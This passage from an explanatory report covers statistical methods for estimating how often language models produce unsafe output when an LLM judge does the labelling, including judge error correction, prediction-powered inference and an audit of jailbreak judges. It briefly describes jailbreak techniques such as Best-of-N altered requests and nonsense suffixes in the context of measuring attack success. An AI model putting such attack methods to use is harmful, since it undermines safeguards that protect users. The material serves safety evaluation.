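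A Beta interval from WildChat would therefore be even less reliable than one from production data. With 50 failures in 100,000 responses, the interval would run from about 38 to 65 per 100,000, but the average error is a factor of 2.44, which would put the realized rate at roughly 20 or 120 per 100,000. WildChat is more useful for roughly ranking models or failures. Sheahan and Carroll also used it to rank 15 models from four developers, with an OpenAI model as the judge, but they had no production rates for the other developers' models. They acknowledge that the judge might favour OpenAI's models.

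### Later forecasts

OpenAI used the method again in its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), which forecast that about 56 in 100,000 responses would potentially violate its harassment policy. The card described the method as still experimental and warned of sometimes significant biases, which were visible when GPT-5.4 replayed its own traffic. Because the card came out with the model, it could not include the actual deployment rates needed to check the forecast.

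The researchers also tried to extend the method to coding agents, which may call tools hundreds of times in one task. An unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the harm that the forecast is meant to prevent, so another language model simulated the tools' responses. The test used about 120,000 tasks from OpenAI employees. A third model compared a real and a simulated version of each task to identify the real one. When the simulator had no extra information, the third model chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulator had the original task record, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to online services.

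Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* describes a more recent simulation with over 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra produced about half as many high-severity warnings as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Both models ran in simulation, so some of the environment error should cancel when they are compared, as it did in the forecasts of direction, and the ratio is probably more reliable than either model's absolute rate.

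## What do judging errors do to the interval?

Most of the intervals so far treat the judge's labels as correct, so the Beta posterior estimates how often the judge labels an output unsafe. When failures are rare, this can be far from the failure rate, because even a careful judge may raise as many false alarms as there are real failures.

### Misses and false alarms

A judge's sensitivity is the probability that it flags an unsafe output, and its specificity is the probability that it passes a safe one. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity misses 10% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 1% of safe ones. Both probabilities depend on a standard for what counts as unsafe, usually a careful human label.

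Let θ be the failure rate, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity. Unsafe outputs contribute Se × θ to the share that the judge flags, and safe ones contribute (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ). The expected observed rate is therefore

p = Se × θ + (1 − Sp)(1 − θ).

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + Sp − 1)/(Se + Sp − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language model judges. The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose labels are unrelated to the truth.

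In the running example, the judge flags 8 of 400 outputs, or 2%. If the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the corrected failure rate is 0.01/0.89, or 1.12%. If its specificity is 98% instead, the corrected rate is zero, because such a judge would flag 2% of outputs even if the model never failed.

| Specificity | Corrected rate, sensitivity 90% | Corrected rate, sensitivity 60% |
|---|---|---|
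| 100% | 2.22% | 3.33% |
| 99.5% | 1.68% | 2.52% |
| 99% | 1.12% | 1.69% |
| 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 97% | −1.15% | −1.75% |

Specificity matters more here because nearly all outputs are safe. The negative rates in the last row mean the judge flagged fewer outputs than expected from false alarms alone, either by chance or because the assumed specificity is wrong.

If the true rate is 1.12% and the judge flags 2% of outputs on average, the ordinary Beta interval contains the true rate in about 59% of tests with 400 prompts. With 4,000 prompts, it does so in fewer than 1% of tests, because the interval narrows around the wrong rate.

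A judge can agree closely with people and still make this error. The judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity agrees with the true label on 98.9% of outputs. Its Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance, is 0.64, which researchers often call "substantial agreement". Yet this judge nearly doubles the measured failure rate. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) warns against using such figures to justify statistical tests on raw judge scores. For many agreement measures on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding in Arawjo's simulations was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

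### Uncertainty about the judge

The evaluator has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from outputs that people have labelled. Suppose the judge flags 90 of 100 outputs that people labelled unsafe and 10 of 1,000 that they labelled safe. With uniform priors, its sensitivity has a Beta(91, 11) posterior and its false-alarm rate has a Beta(11, 991) posterior. The 95% interval for the false-alarm rate is 0.55% to 1.83%.

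To include this uncertainty, she draws θ from its uniform prior and the two error rates from their posteriors, calculates p for each draw, and weights the draw by p⁸(1 − p)³⁹², the likelihood of 8 flags in 400 outputs. The resulting posterior for θ has a mean of about 1.4% and a 95% interval from roughly 0.1% to 3.3%. The ordinary posterior had a mean of 2.24% and an interval from 1.03% to 3.89%.

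Most of the remaining width comes from having only 400 prompts. But even if the evaluator ran an unlimited number and the judge flagged exactly 2% of them, the interval would still run from about 0.3% to 1.6%. To narrow it further, she would need more human labels.

A simpler method draws p from its own Beta posterior and applies the correction to every draw. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) does this with 200,000 draws and Jeffreys priors. The correction reduced the difference between two test conditions from 11.3 to 3.2 percentage points, with an interval from −14.6 to 19.7, so the data could no longer establish which condition had the higher rate.

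This method can produce negative rates, especially when few safe outputs have human labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one specificity estimate was based on three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it were negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) estimates a specificity of 96.8% from 94 examples and sets the corrected rate to zero whenever the observed rate is below 3.2%. That threshold is uncertain, because with 3 false alarms in 94 examples and a uniform prior, the false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 9.0%.

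The correction also fails when the judge flags nothing, because the formula then gives zero or less, whatever the sensitivity. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations with no flags in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. A posterior for θ would at least give an upper bound. If a judge catches 20% of failures and flags none of 300 outputs, the one-sided 95% bound is about 5%, compared with 1% for a perfect judge.

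Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, estimate the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together by maximum likelihood. They restrict each error rate to a 75% credible interval from its Beta posterior, which prevents implausible values when human labels are scarce. Their method had up to 9% lower mean squared error than comparable methods, and up to 30% lower when they fitted separate error rates according to the judge's confidence. But the restriction reduces variance by adding some bias, so the interval may be miscalibrated even when the point estimate is more accurate.

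### When the error rates do not transfer

The correction assumes that, for outputs with the same true label, the judge is equally likely to misjudge one from the validation sample and one from the test. This is often false when the two samples contain different prompts.

Suppose an evaluator validates a judge on ordinary conversations, where its specificity is 99.5%, and then uses it on jailbreaks, where its specificity is 98%. If the model never fails, the judge still flags 2% of outputs. Correcting for a sensitivity of 90% and the validated specificity of 99.5% gives an estimated failure rate of 0.015/0.895, or 1.7%. More human labels from ordinary conversations would narrow the interval around this wrong estimate.

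False alarms can cluster too. If a role-play template makes refusals look like compliance, the judge may flag many variants of that template, which produces a design effect even if the model's real failures are independent.

A judge's overall accuracy gives little protection against a misleading failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each produce unsafe output in half of all attacks, with a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The expected attack success rate under this judge is 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, a difference that comes entirely from the judge's errors. These rates correspond to a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 84% on the first system, and 90% and 70% on the second.

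Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges frequently mistook a safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, although such false alarms were rare for other models. They also argue that jailbreaks with nonsense suffixes may cause more false alarms, because the suffixes can make a model hallucinate responses that judges count as successes. Differences in sensitivity would also matter. If a judge caught 90% of unsafe outputs about cyberattacks but only 60% of those about biology, an evaluator who used the first figure to correct a biology test would underestimate the failure rate by a third, even if the judge raised no false alarms.

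Using the same judge error rates to correct two models' scores can reverse their comparison. An error in the assumed false-alarm rate shifts the corrected rate by roughly that error divided by J, so the shift is largest for weak judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models on biology questions, on which Gemma 3 was truly 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. Gemma was 13 points behind in that judge's uncorrected scores, and 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49) after correction with shared error rates.

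### An audit of safety judges

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examined how well judges work when the attack, model or topic changes, using 6,642 human-verified labels. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench to four open-weight models, directly and through four kinds of attack. People then rated the outputs flagged by a judge called StrongREJECT from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful.

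They compared four other judges with the human ratings on a subset of 2,746 outputs, half of them harmful. On average, the judges did only slightly better than a coin flip. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. For direct requests, for instance, HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of the outputs from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing a judge's threshold did not fix this. On Llama's outputs, the JailJudge model had a 48% to 64% chance, depending on the attack, of scoring a random harmful output above a random harmless one.

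Accuracy also varied by topic and by individual request. Agreement among judges did not reliably indicate accuracy, since on several requests they were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. When the researchers kept only the 41 requests that judges handled best, average accuracy rose to 70%.

These accuracies are much lower than they would be in an ordinary test, because StrongREJECT had already removed most of the obvious refusals. Suppose StrongREJECT flags 200 of 10,000 safe outputs, and a second judge flags 80 of those 200 but none of the rest. The second judge's specificity is 60% on the 200 flagged outputs but 99.2% on all 10,000. The audit is good evidence that judges often misclassify ambiguous outputs and that their errors vary with the attack and model. But it can't provide the specificity needed for a Rogan–Gladen correction of a whole test. It also can't provide StrongREJECT's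 sensitivity, because nobody labelled the outputs that StrongREJECT didn't flag.

The researchers instead multiplied attack success rates by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that people rated harmful. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries many randomly altered versions of a request, had the highest success rate before this adjustment and the lowest after it. False alarms accumulate over repeated attempts. If the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of safe outputs, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one of 1,000 safe outputs. Request-level success rates are therefore more vulnerable to false alarms than attempt-level ones, and the researchers recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request.

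Multiplying by precision removes false alarms but does not correct for misses, so the result estimates the failure rate times the sensitivity, which could be far too low. *JailMeter* (2026) reports that a StrongREJECT judge based on GPT-4o mini caught only 25.7% of successful jailbreaks in another labelled set. Precision also changes with the failure rate. A judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity has a precision of 91% when the model fails 10% of the time, but 8% when it fails 0.1% of the time. The audit's overall precision is unclear because the paper reports that people rated 1,437 outputs harmful and gives this as 78% of the total, but 1,437 is 22% of the total.

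### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The judge labels a large set of outputs, and both the judge and people label a small one. The estimate is

judge's rate on the large set − (judge's rate − human rate) on the small set.

Suppose the judge flags 2.0% of 10,000 outputs. In a further 500 outputs, which people also review, the judge flags 10 (2.0%) and people find 6 unsafe (1.2%). The judge's rate is 0.8 percentage points too high on this second sample, and subtracting that from the 2.0% in the first sample gives an estimated failure rate of 1.2%.

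A variant called PPI++ controls how much the judge contributes:

human rate on the small set + λ × (judge's rate on the large set − judge's rate on the small set).

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. The evaluator chooses λ to minimise the variance. When the true failure rate is 1.12% and the judge has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the standard error is 0.47 percentage points with the 500 human labels alone, 0.49 with PPI and 0.36 with PPI++. Ordinary PPI is slightly worse than using the human labels alone because the judge disagrees with people about as often as the model fails.

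Both methods require the human-labelled outputs to be a random sample from the same population as the large set. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu et al., 2026) assumes that outputs are independent and that the decision to label one depends on neither its true label nor the judge's. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most applications to AI evaluation make a similar assumption, although some recent extensions let the evaluator use earlier results to decide which labels to collect. The audit's labels cover only flagged outputs, so they would not qualify for ordinary PPI. Related prompts also violate the independence assumption, as they do for the Beta posterior.

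PPI also has the transfer problem. Fiedler shows that if an evaluator uses human labels from one model to correct the judge's rate for another, the λ that removes the bias is 1/J, which turns PPI++ into the Rogan–Gladen correction. With human labels from each model, PPI++ gave the right sign for the difference in the biology comparison, but its interval of 5.9 to 23.7 points did not contain the true value of 4.8.

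### How well the corrected intervals cover

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. They estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three other models, using 414 to 494 comparisons per pair and either GPT-4o mini or GPT-5.2 as the judge. For each of 1,000 random splits, they treated 10% of the human choices as known and calculated 90% intervals for the win rate over all the comparisons.

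| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | As low as 0% | Not compared |
| Rogan–Gladen | 100% | 76–96 |
| PPI | Slightly above 90% | 35–44 |
| PPI++ | Close to 90% | 27–30 |

PPI++ was well calibrated, while the Rogan–Gladen intervals were too wide to be useful because the judges were weak. However, an ordinary 90% interval from the 41 to 49 human choices alone would have been about 23 to 26 points wide, so the judges' labels don't seem to have made the estimates more precise. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reports coverage of 89% to 95% for PPI on three sets of questions with 5% of the answers labelled, but the true coverage on each set could be below 80%.

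Neither result provides much evidence about rare failures. The true win rates on Chatbot Arena were between 45% and 52%, and the lowest true rate in Chen and colleagues' simulations was 10%. Arawjo's software requires at least 15 human labels before it applies PPI. At a failure rate of 2%, a random sample of 15 outputs has a 74% chance of containing no failures.

An evaluator can use human labels more efficiently by labelling flagged and unflagged outputs at different known rates and reweighting the results. Suppose the judge flags 200 of 10,000 outputs. People label all 200, find 101 unsafe, and label a random 300 of the other 9,800. If the judge misses 10% of failures, there is about a 71% chance that these 300 contain no unsafe outputs. In that case, a uniform prior gives a 95% interval of 1.0% to 2.2% for the share of the 10,000 outputs that are unsafe. The whole width comes from failures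 the judge may have missed.
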